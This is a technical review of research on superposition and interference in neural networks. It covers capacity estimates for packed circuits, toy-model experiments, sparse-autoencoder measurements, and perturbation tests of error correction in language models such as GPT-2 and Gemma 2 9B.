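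For example, in a network of width d = 4,000 with T = 1,000 circuits of width w = 10, of which z = 5 are active, the error relative to a circuit's own activity is about 0.11 in layer 1 and 0.18 in layer 2. Each further layer adds a roughly independent contribution, so the error in active circuits grows with the square root of the number of layers and reaches about 0.53 in layer 10. The error in inactive circuits stays near 0.11.

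### How many circuits fit

For typical errors to stay small, (w/d)·√(zT) must be well below 1, so T must be well below d²/(zw²). Making every circuit work on every input is harder. There are at most about Tᶻ ways to choose the active circuits. As with the worst AND gate in a single layer, the largest of that many normal errors exceeds the typical one by a logarithmic factor, here of order √(z·log T), which gives

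worst error ≈ (zw/d)·√(T·log T)

The number of circuits that fit is therefore of order d²/(z²w²), up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the worst error is about as large as the signal, so 1,000 circuits are too many for reliable computation on every input. This step assumes that errors are roughly normal and nearly independent from one choice of active circuits to another, which is plausible for a sum of many small contributions but not proved here.

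The result resembles Adler and Shavit's. The circuits have Tw² weights per layer and the large network has d², so the limit on T means the circuits cannot have more weights in total than the network that contains them. The additional factor z² accounts for interference.

An earlier version of this construction reached a similar conclusion by a faulty calculation. It placed the circuits along random directions, so that every circuit overlapped slightly with every other. Its interference estimate was correct for one layer but underestimated how errors build up across layers. With random directions, these errors grow too large. The corrected version confines each circuit to a small set of neurons. Its capacity is lower than the original estimate by a factor of z, but it still grows with the number of weights.

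### The assumption that inactive circuits ignore small inputs

The estimate depends on inactive circuits staying at zero when they receive a small input, which a negative bias can ensure. Network neurons that only inactive circuits use then output nothing, so noise can reach the next layer only through the few neurons that active circuits use. Otherwise, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Tw/d). In the example, that is 1.6 per layer, or about 60 over nine layers.

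How much noise an inactive circuit must ignore depends on S, the number of copies. In the worst case, the circuit shares a neuron with each of the z active circuits and picks up z/S of their signal. More copies reduce this, but S is limited because no two circuits may share a pair of neurons in a block. In the example, each block has 400 neurons, which form 79,800 pairs. With 13 copies each, 1,000 circuits use 78,000 pairs, so a fourteenth copy is impossible. The worst case is then at least 5/13, or about 0.38.

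This tolerance is an interference budget for a whole circuit. A circuit that exceeds it behaves like an active one, which raises z and adds noise to all the others. The danger is greatest when circuits do similar things, because the estimate assumes uncorrelated weights, and errors from similar circuits can add up systematically instead of partly cancelling.

### Computing without any noise

Another construction has no interference, but it allows only one active circuit at a time (z = 1). It divides the d neurons of a layer into d/w blocks of w neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i, along with labels that identify i and j. The first layer of the circuit sends the result from block i to block j, while the label for j gives every other block a large negative bias that forces it to zero. The next layer sends the result from j back to i, and the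 process repeats until the circuit has finished.

A d × d weight matrix contains (d/w)² smaller w × w matrices, one for each pair of blocks. Each circuit has one of these to itself, so (d/w)² circuits fit without sharing any weights, or 16,384 circuits for w = 8 and d = 1,024. The network needs two extra layers to load the input and unload the output, and about 135 extra neurons for the labels. The number of circuits is close to the maximum that its parameters could specify.

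The argument for such a restrictive design is that noise in intermediate layers makes the other estimates hard to trust. A trained network can greatly amplify small changes in its input, and formulas that give only orders of magnitude do not show how large this effect is. The estimate for packed circuits, for example, assumes that a circuit's own weights leave the size of an error roughly unchanged. If the weights doubled the error in each layer, it would grow about 500-fold over nine layers. This argument favors a construction that works perfectly on most inputs and fails completely on the rest, because its failure rate is a definite number.

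This objection is weaker for on/off features, since Adler and Shavit's network removes all noise after each step. It is much stronger for circuits that compute with graded values, which a network cannot simply round. The zero-error design does not fully answer the objection for these circuits, because its method of silencing every block but one does not extend directly to several active circuits. It also requires the input to specify which circuit to run, which a language model would have to determine.

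## Experiments on small networks with known features

The proofs about computing over many layers use weights chosen by a designer. Experiments on small trained networks test whether ordinary training finds similar arrangements, and experiments on small hand-built networks test whether the error estimates hold when a network runs. In both cases the experimenters generate the features, so they know when a readout is wrong.

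### What the 2022 toy models learned

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of m feature values into d numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network read each feature along its own direction, added a bias and applied a ReLU. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by a weight called its *importance*.

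One network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When features were active on every input, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and ignored the other 15. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in shared dimensions, starting with the less important ones.

The earlier example of two features in one dimension also shows how sparsity and importance trade off. The network can drop either feature or store both in opposite directions. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has a lower importance I. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing costs nothing unless both features are active. Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, for an average cost of (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing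 is therefore better if

p < 2I / (1 + 2.5I)

If the features are equally important, this means each is active on fewer than 57% of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%. Trained networks switched abruptly between these arrangements as sparsity and importance changed.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions form a regular pentagon. A single active feature of strength 1 produces readouts of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readouts, and a negative bias can also remove the 0.31 readouts. The trained networks had longer directions, which made up for the signal lost to the bias.

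A bias cannot fix inputs that contain only two features when those features are not neighbours. Each feature lowers the other's readout to 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 0.62. No common threshold gives the right answer, because the absent feature has the highest readout. About 1% of inputs are of this kind.

Larger networks, which represented 400 features in 30 dimensions, arranged them in small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The groups were perpendicular to one another, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

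Such groups produce a different pattern of errors from random directions. Suppose a layer with 4,000 dimensions stores 8,000 on/off features, 20 of them active, in opposite pairs. Most readouts have no interference, but about one input in 42 contains both members of some pair, and the layer then misses both. With random directions, every readout has a little interference, but the layer would misfire on only about one input in 160 million. Squared error is nevertheless lower for the pairs, at about 0.05 per input, than for random directions, at about 0.17 even with the best bias and length. A network that minimises average squared error can therefore misfire far more often than necessary.

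### From partial to full representation

The 2022 experiments mostly used few enough features to draw. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features. On average, 50 of them were active, with strengths between 0 and 2.

In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features, and those with about 350 or more dimensions represented all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurred whether a network represented some or all of the features.

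The transition comes from a trade-off between dropping a feature and representing it with interference. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, about (4/3)·k/m in this set-up. Representing it adds an interference error of about (2/3)·(k²/(dm))·log(m/k), which shrinks as the network gets wider. The two errors are comparable when d is of order k·log(m/k), the same expression that governs recovery in compressed sensing. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives about 265 dimensions. The formula is exact only for very large networks, which may explain why the trained ones needed somewhat more dimensions.

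A network can store every feature and still read them out unreliably. At a width of 350, interference in this experiment has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so without a bias, roughly one in eight absent features would read above 0.5. By the earlier rule of 8k·ln m, on/off features would need about 3,700 dimensions for misfires to be rare, but networks trained on squared error start to store every feature at about a tenth of that width.

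When some features occurred more often than others, the networks represented the rare ones last. They also gave frequent features more room, which reduced interference with those features. This matters for safety if a rarely active feature controls an important decision, because that feature would have more interference than the average across all features.

Guo and colleagues also trained a variant in which all directions had the same length. The variance of the overlaps reached its theoretical minimum, so training could lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the interference distribution. It made large positive values rarer than a normal distribution predicts, because these values pass through the ReLU on absent features. The effect weakens as the ratio of features to dimensions grows. For 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the normal approximation should be close near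 the centre, but even a slight skew could matter seven standard deviations out.

### When interference helps

The features in these experiments were mostly unrelated, but real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used words from Wikipedia text as known features with realistic correlations. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and a network of the 2022 design had to compress and reconstruct that record.

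The networks used these correlations. As an extreme case, suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together. The network can store both words along one direction, each as a vector with a squared length of 0.5. When both are present, each readout receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which add up to the correct value of 1. The contribution from the other word is interference, and without it the readout would be only 0.5.

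The trained networks learned a weaker version of this. They arranged the months in a circle, because months close together in the year tend to occur in the same passages. They placed "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of "December" raised the readout of "Christmas". In a passage that mentioned every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" cancelled out. A ReLU and a negative bias removed much of the unhelpful interference.

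Narrow layers and *weight decay*, a common training rule that penalises large weights, favour this arrangement. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten used opposite pairs. Weight decay favours arrangements that rely on correlations because storing m features separately requires squared lengths that add up to about m, while relying fully on correlations requires only d. In the Wikipedia test, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

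Elhage and colleagues had seen part of this in 2022. Their networks made correlated features perpendicular when there was room and placed them close together when there was not. With even less room, they merged each correlated pair into a single direction.

Helpful interference depends on the correlations that produced it. If "December" appears without "Christmas" in the extreme example, both words have a readout of 0.5, exactly at the threshold, which leaves no margin for either. An estimate that treats all interference as random noise would overestimate the harm in ordinary passages and underestimate it for unusual combinations. Measuring interference on familiar text can therefore miss the inputs where it does the most damage.

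### Computing with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this normally takes two neurons per feature, but when features were sparse, their networks used shared neurons for some of them.

In one arrangement, most of the interference fell on one feature's readout. A neuron received feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sent its output to A's readout with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. When B was −1, the neuron added the correct 1 to B's readout and only 0.25 to A's. When A was 1, it added the correct 1 to A's readout but also an erroneous 4 to B's. Another neuron that responded to A corrected this error by pushing B's readout below zero, which the final ReLU then set to zero. As a result, B's true value could be lost when both features were active.

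Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether training finds the universal AND construction, in which each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs. He trained networks, usually with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active. The networks learned a denser solution in which each neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output.

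For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes by the signs of their two weights. To compute AND, the readout adds the classes whose signs match and subtracts those whose signs differ. If only one of the two inputs is active, it raises one added class and one subtracted class equally, so its effect cancels. If both are active, they raise only the class with two positive weights. Other active inputs disturb this balance, but averaging over many neurons reduces the disturbance. The error grew gradually as Newgas removed neurons. With ten or more active inputs, some networks learned solutions that barely computed AND.

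The networks kept this dense arrangement even when there were enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron. This is consistent with the theoretical construction, which is sparse only in very large networks. For m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons, its connection probability of log²m/√d is about 0.67.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A lower loss alone does not show that a network computes in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. The network appeared to beat the obvious strategy of computing 50 of the ReLUs and ignoring the rest, but they suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

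In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The stream had room for 100 perpendicular directions, but random ones overlap by about 0.03, so each output contained a small mixture of the other inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling part of this mixture, which was a linear task in addition to computing the 100 ReLUs.

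The gain grew with the size of the mixing term and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed the term. The neurons' learned directions also lay mostly in the part of the space where mixing was strongest. The network corrected some interference but did not compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the training loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the source of the mixing and trained the network to compute ReLU(x) for 100 features, with two active on average. When trained on squared error, the network learned 50 features almost perfectly and did not learn the other 50. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The best strategy without shared neurons had a fourth-power loss about 26 times as high as this network's.

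The trained network resembled the codes in the proofs. Each feature activated five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons to check that these sets of neurons identified the features. The output switched to the other feature every time.

The network also limited interference by outputting only about 0.81 times a feature's correct value, which reduced leakage into the many inactive features by the same proportion. Codes designed by hand came close to the trained network's loss if they avoided large overlaps. Otherwise, their loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's. Repeatedly swapping connections to reduce overlaps lowered the best design's loss to 1.12 times the trained network's.

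### What the loss exponent changes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that networks spread the error evenly at every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8. A linear version of the task suggests why 2 is the dividing line. Suppose a network passes 100 features through 50 dimensions without ReLUs, and one feature of strength 1 is active. If the network keeps half the features and drops the rest, the error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it averages 0.5 under any exponent.

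Alternatively, the network can treat all features alike. It then recovers half of the active feature's value and spreads small errors over the other 99. The squared errors again add up to 0.5, so both solutions have the same squared loss. The fourth powers of the errors add up to only about 0.06, because raising a small error to a higher power makes it almost negligible.

An error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of size 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. The higher exponent is closer to what an interference budget requires, since only a large error changes a decision. In the earlier example of 8,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, squared error favored opposite pairs, whereas the fourth power favors random directions, which are more reliable. The loss per input stays at about 0.05 for opposite pairs but falls to about 0.004 for random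 directions.

Even with a higher exponent, rare errors add little to the loss, because it is still an average over inputs. An error of size 1 that affects one output in a million adds as much to the loss as a constant error of 0.001 under squared loss, or of about 0.03 under the fourth power. Training would still lead to the rare failure if that modestly reduced routine error.

Language models are trained on a different loss from either of these, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right token. When a wrong token's score is far above the right one's, this loss grows only in proportion to the gap, so it penalises large errors in the final scores less than squared error would. How it penalises errors in earlier features is unknown, so neither toy result shows directly how a language model arranges its features.

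### A hand-built network that collapses

These trained networks computed in a single layer. The construction that packs T small circuits into one large network was tested over several layers, with weights set by hand. The large network had d = 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit had a width of w = 4 and six layers, counting the input, and rotated a two-dimensional vector five times, once in each layer after the input. The network held 557 circuits, the most that the method for allocating neurons allowed with six copies of each circuit neuron. Only 250 circuits would have fit if each had its own neurons.

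A plain rotation passes on any noise it receives, so an inactive circuit would not stay at zero. Each circuit therefore also had an on/off indicator a, which was 1 for active circuits and 0 for inactive ones. Two of its four neurons carried the vector and the other two updated the indicator:

new a = ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

This is the restoring function from the discussion of error-correcting codes, with the same cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75. If noise raises an inactive circuit's indicator to 0.4, the next layers reduce it to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. If noise raises it to 0.6, they increase it to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, and the circuit switches on by mistake. The tipping point is 0.5 if no new noise arrives.

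Each layer adds new noise. An inactive circuit averages over six copies, so if it shares a neuron with an active circuit, it picks up a sixth of that circuit's indicator, or about 0.17. The next layer removes this noise because it is below 0.25. An inactive circuit that shares neurons with two active circuits picks up 0.33, part of which passes through, and one that shares neurons with three picks up 0.5. Overlaps with two or three active circuits are common among the 557 circuits, since about 13% of inactive circuits share a neuron with any given active one.

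| Active circuits | Inactive circuits expected to exceed 0.25 from direct overlap | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | about 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | about 27 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

"Guessing" here means always answering with the average vector, which is zero and gives an error of 1. The second column is calculated from the overlaps, and the last two are measured.

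The network failed through a chain reaction that the researchers call a "seizure". Noise switched on neurons that should have been off, and these passed on more noise, which switched on more neurons. The indicators of inactive circuits seem to have failed first. The indicators of active circuits stayed exact in the early layers because the errors on their two neurons cancelled, but they eventually failed too.

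The error estimate for packed circuits assumes that noise never switches on an unused neuron. With one active circuit, it gives an error of only about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1, which is no better than guessing. The estimate worked well while errors were small but did not predict the collapse.

The researchers report that their framework works when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. The run with 557 circuits failed at a value of 0.0089, which is consistent with this limit. With w = 4 and d = 1,000, however, the limit allows only 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without interference if each circuit had its own neurons. Superposition therefore offers no benefit within the limit at this network size.

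The benefit grows with the square of the width, so it should appear in wider networks if the limit stays the same. A network with 4,000 neurons per layer could then hold 4,000 such circuits instead of 1,000. Nobody has tested this at that width. The limit may also depend on how many circuits are active and what they compute.

Better error correction could postpone the collapse. The network could store the indicators once and copy them from layer to layer, but only if the same circuits stay active throughout. Extra layers could clean up the indicators, but they could clean up the vectors only if the rotations used a fixed set of angles. The researchers meant the design as a general method, and they say a network built only for rotations could do better.

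The result makes it harder to explain how language models store so many facts. The researchers suggest that the circuits for recalling facts may be shallow, so errors have fewer layers to build up in. Many facts may also share a circuit. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a model could use the same neurons to produce it. In early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent pieces, one of the researchers rarely found more pieces than a layer has neurons. If that holds for larger models, they may run far fewer independent circuits than the theoretical maximum and use less of their interference budget.

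## Perturbation tests of error correction in language models

Calculating how much of its interference budget a language model uses requires knowing how many features are active at once and how much their directions overlap. For real models, researchers have only estimates of these quantities, which depend heavily on the method. They can also test for error correction directly by disturbing a model's activations and checking whether later layers undo the disturbance.

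### How many features are active at once

Most estimates of k, the number of active features, come from sparse autoencoders. But the people who train an autoencoder choose how many of its directions should be active per token on average, so that number is a setting rather than a measurement. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active directions per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists released autoencoders for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B that have about 36 to 120 active per token.

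Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, asked whether there is one correct value of k, the number of active directions in a sparse autoencoder. They began with artificial data that had 50 known features, 11 of them active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active directions recovered the features, but one with only five mixed together features that tend to occur together. With five active directions, the mixed directions reproduced the activations better than the true ones, with a mean squared error of 2.73 instead of 4.88. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features or the right k.

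In the artificial data, the autoencoder's directions overlapped least when the number of active directions per token was set correctly. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the overlap rose sharply when this number was set below about 200. Autoencoders near that setting also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that involve predicting a property of the text from a few directions. The figure of 200 is rough, because in one Gemma layer a wide range of settings did about equally well, and in another a setting of 750 seemed too high for some directions and too low for others.

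Any estimate of reliability depends heavily on how many features are assumed to be active. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. With that many dimensions and on/off features in random directions, the earlier calculation gives an absent feature a misfire chance of about one in 13,500 when 40 features are active, but one in 22 when 200 are. Comparing only the number of active features exaggerates the difference, because interference depends on their squared strengths. If most of the 200 are weak, they may interfere no more than 40 strong ones.

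Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to allow for this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* by counting each feature in proportion to its strength. On artificial data, their measure was accurate only up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so it cannot confirm or rule out a figure of 200.

### The part of activations that autoencoders miss

The released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B leave roughly 12% to 30% of the variation in the activations unexplained. This remainder could matter for the interference budget because, as Li and colleagues proved for their idealised layer, unrelated content in the activations adds to the interference on every readout. If a quarter of the variation were unrelated content, the chance of a misfire with 40 active features would rise from one in 13,500 to about one in 2,000.

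Nobody knows how much of the remainder consists of features that the autoencoders have not learned yet. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the remainder into a part that a linear map could predict from the original activations and a part that it could not. The predictable part was about half of the total, though it ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. It shrank as autoencoders grew, as expected if it contained features that larger autoencoders can learn. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, even when autoencoders grew many times larger with the same number of active directions.

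Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the part of the error that a linear map could not predict. These autoencoders reconstructed it poorly and found less interpretable directions in it. This part of the error still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it is not harmless noise. Training on narrower data does not remove it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general ones, but a linear map could predict less of that error.

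High scores on other tests do not prove that the recovered features are real. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Overlap in wider models

Overlap is easier to measure at a model's output, where each token in the vocabulary has a known direction. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated these tokens as features in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell as model width d increased, roughly in proportion to 1/d. Random directions follow the same rule, so the result is not evidence that training arranges the directions especially well.

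Liu and colleagues also measured the next-token loss of these trained models on several evaluation datasets. They fitted the loss as a term proportional to 1/d^α plus a constant that depended on the dataset and the model family, and obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent describes how the loss falls with width, not how the overlap does. A toy model much like the one from 2022 connects the two. When it stored all its features, interference caused most of the loss, which fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. If interference also caused much of the loss in language models, one would therefore expect an exponent near 1. The evidence is indirect because wider models usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from computation inside those layers would have to shrink at a similar rate.

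Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap, but interference falls only if the number of active features less than doubles. Deng and colleagues found some support for this condition in the token vectors of small language models, where the number of active features grew more slowly than the width.

### Activation plateaus

Perturbation experiments test how a disturbance at one layer affects the layers after it. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream at an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. This flat stretch is called an *activation plateau*. It did not appear when the experiment started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

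A plateau by itself is weak evidence of error correction. Rotating a vector by 40 degrees moves it by about two thirds of its length, but GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a disturbance in a random direction typically changes any one readout by only 1/√768, or about 4%, of the disturbance's length. Ordinary margins could absorb much of that change. A commenter on the report also objected that a model that works correctly should respond similarly to similar inputs, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the objection does not explain how the model does this, and that some form of error correction still seemed necessary.

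Plateaus are at least a product of training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed activations step by step from those of one text to those of another, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated texts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For texts that differed only in whether they described a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at an even rate. In untrained models, the change was close to even, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models.

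In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately with nonlinear neurons. Holding the outputs of these blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter with each layer, as expected if the model corrects errors gradually, but some pairs of texts produced no plateaus.

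It is less clear that the layers remove a disturbance completely. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when a vector was added to the residual stream, its component along the original direction decayed exponentially through later layers, and the stream as a whole turned back towards its undisturbed direction. By contrast, *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that small disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank only near the end. Their size at each layer was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. A step that rounded small errors to zero, as in the constructions of Adler and Shavit, would not produce this proportionality. A plateau is therefore better described as a region of low sensitivity than as one where errors disappear.

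*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones made by combining a realistic number of autoencoder directions. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus, so the stability of the output around real activations seems to depend on structure that a simple sum of these directions lacks.

### Why correction must distinguish between directions

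A useful correction step must shrink interference more than it shrinks features. The theory of computing over many layers therefore predicts that a network should respond more to a change along a feature direction than to a change of the same size in some other direction.

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel moved one real activation towards another, assuming that the difference between two activations consists mostly of features. The output changed sooner than it did for random directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this comparison was flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real activations gave almost the same result as random vectors with matching statistics. Heimersheim then added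 a note to the earlier report saying that he had less confidence in its result.

Perturbations along autoencoder directions changed the output more than those along uniformly random directions, but whether their effect exceeded the improved baseline depended on the type of autoencoder and its sparsity setting. A direction can also have a strong effect simply because many later calculations use it, so the sensitivity of single directions is a poor test of error correction.

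### The exponent test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a test that compares disturbances along two directions with disturbances along mixtures of them. Suppose a disturbance takes effect only when it raises one of two feature readouts by 0.5. A disturbance of length 0.6 along either direction is enough. One of the same length pointing halfway between them raises each readout by only 0.42 and has no effect; it would need a length of 0.71. Without separate thresholds, the response might depend only on the total length, and the mixture would work as well as either direction alone.

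The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and went as follows:

1. Take the residual stream h at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token text.
2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a direction u, without changing its length. The new vector is cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u, where u has length one and is perpendicular to h.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the residual stream has moved at the second-to-last layer. Use the median over 30 texts.
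4. Increase α until this distance crosses a threshold. The angle where it does is the *plateau-breaking angle*. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest response that both can reach on their own.
5. Repeat this for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

Each plateau-breaking angle gives a point whose coordinates, x and y, are the components of the disturbance along the two directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted these points with a *superellipse*, a curve of the form

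(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

where x₀ and y₀ are the components needed when each direction acts alone. Dividing by them removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so the exponent p describes only how mixtures compare with pure directions.

If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and after the division it is a circle. Every mixture then breaks the plateau at the same distance, and nothing marks out the two original directions. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards between the axes, so a mixture has to be longer to have the same effect. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a square, which corresponds to a separate threshold for each direction. The extra length that an even mixture needs follows from the formula:

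| Exponent p | Extra length needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 3.4 | 15% |
| No limit (separate thresholds) | 41% |

More generally, p = 2 is not enough under superposition because the response is then a sum of squared components, which a d × d matrix describes completely. Such a matrix has at most d principal axes, so the response cannot peak along each of many more than d feature directions. Even with fewer features than dimensions, some mixture of two highly sensitive features would have a stronger effect than the least sensitive feature, unless all directions had the same effect. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

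### What the test found

The true features of a language model are not known, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested several kinds of candidates. *Contrastive* directions are average differences between the activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these for natural languages, programming languages, and concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense. They then tested the 318 pairs with an overlap below 0.1. They also tested autoencoder directions and directions that an optimiser had chosen for their large effect on a later layer.

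The controls included random directions and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The strictest control was an average difference between randomly paired texts. It matches the contrastive directions except that its pairs share no concept.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
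| Autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Chosen for large effect | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences of random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The wealth–gender pair gave p = 2.40, and its points lay within about 1% of the fitted curve on average. Adding the two directions together also steered the model's writing as intended. The model continued a neutral prompt about meeting someone by describing a homeless woman who had no money.

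The result for contrastive directions held in five other models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B). It also held under changes to the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the way of measuring the response. Mean exponents stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. The main results come from a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma as an exception to their findings on plateaus. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

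The method was checked on a toy network with known features. The network had 1,024 neurons and removed noise from inputs with 4,096 to 16,384 features, two of them active. The true feature directions gave exponents from 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the exponents for contrastive directions in language models. The exponent for a language model's true features could therefore be well above 2.3. But the toy network had two layers and an unusual activation function, so its exponents are a poor guide to the true value in language models.

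### Other explanations

Random directions pass through the same nonlinear layers and give an exponent of 2, so those layers alone do not explain the result. The principal components carry the largest variations in the activations and also give about 2, so large variation along a direction is not a sufficient explanation either.

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, is harder to exclude as an explanation. The exponent stayed above 2 when the disturbance was an addition instead of a rotation. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found nearly identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation, but that model was an ordinary GPT-2 retrained to work without it. Nobody has reported the exponent for such a model.

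Another possibility is that real activations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that later layers push disturbed activations back towards the surface. This would be error correction of a kind, but without fixed feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this explanation is broadly consistent with their data.

An exponent above 2 does not establish superposition either, because a network with perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also produce one. The argument about principal axes applies only if a model has more privileged directions than dimensions, but the experiment tested 33 contrastive directions in a model with 3,584 dimensions. The exponent also does not reliably identify features, since preliminary searches for directions with a high exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

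The main limitation is that p describes the shape of the plateau's edge, not its size, so it does not measure how much interference a model removes. The fit divides each component by the value at which that direction alone breaks the plateau, so a model that tolerates a rotation of 5 degrees and one that tolerates 50 could have the same exponent. The threshold is also set at half of a very large response, far from the small errors that overlapping features cause in normal use. Finally, a disturbance may leave the later layers unchanged because they never read it, rather than because some step removes it.

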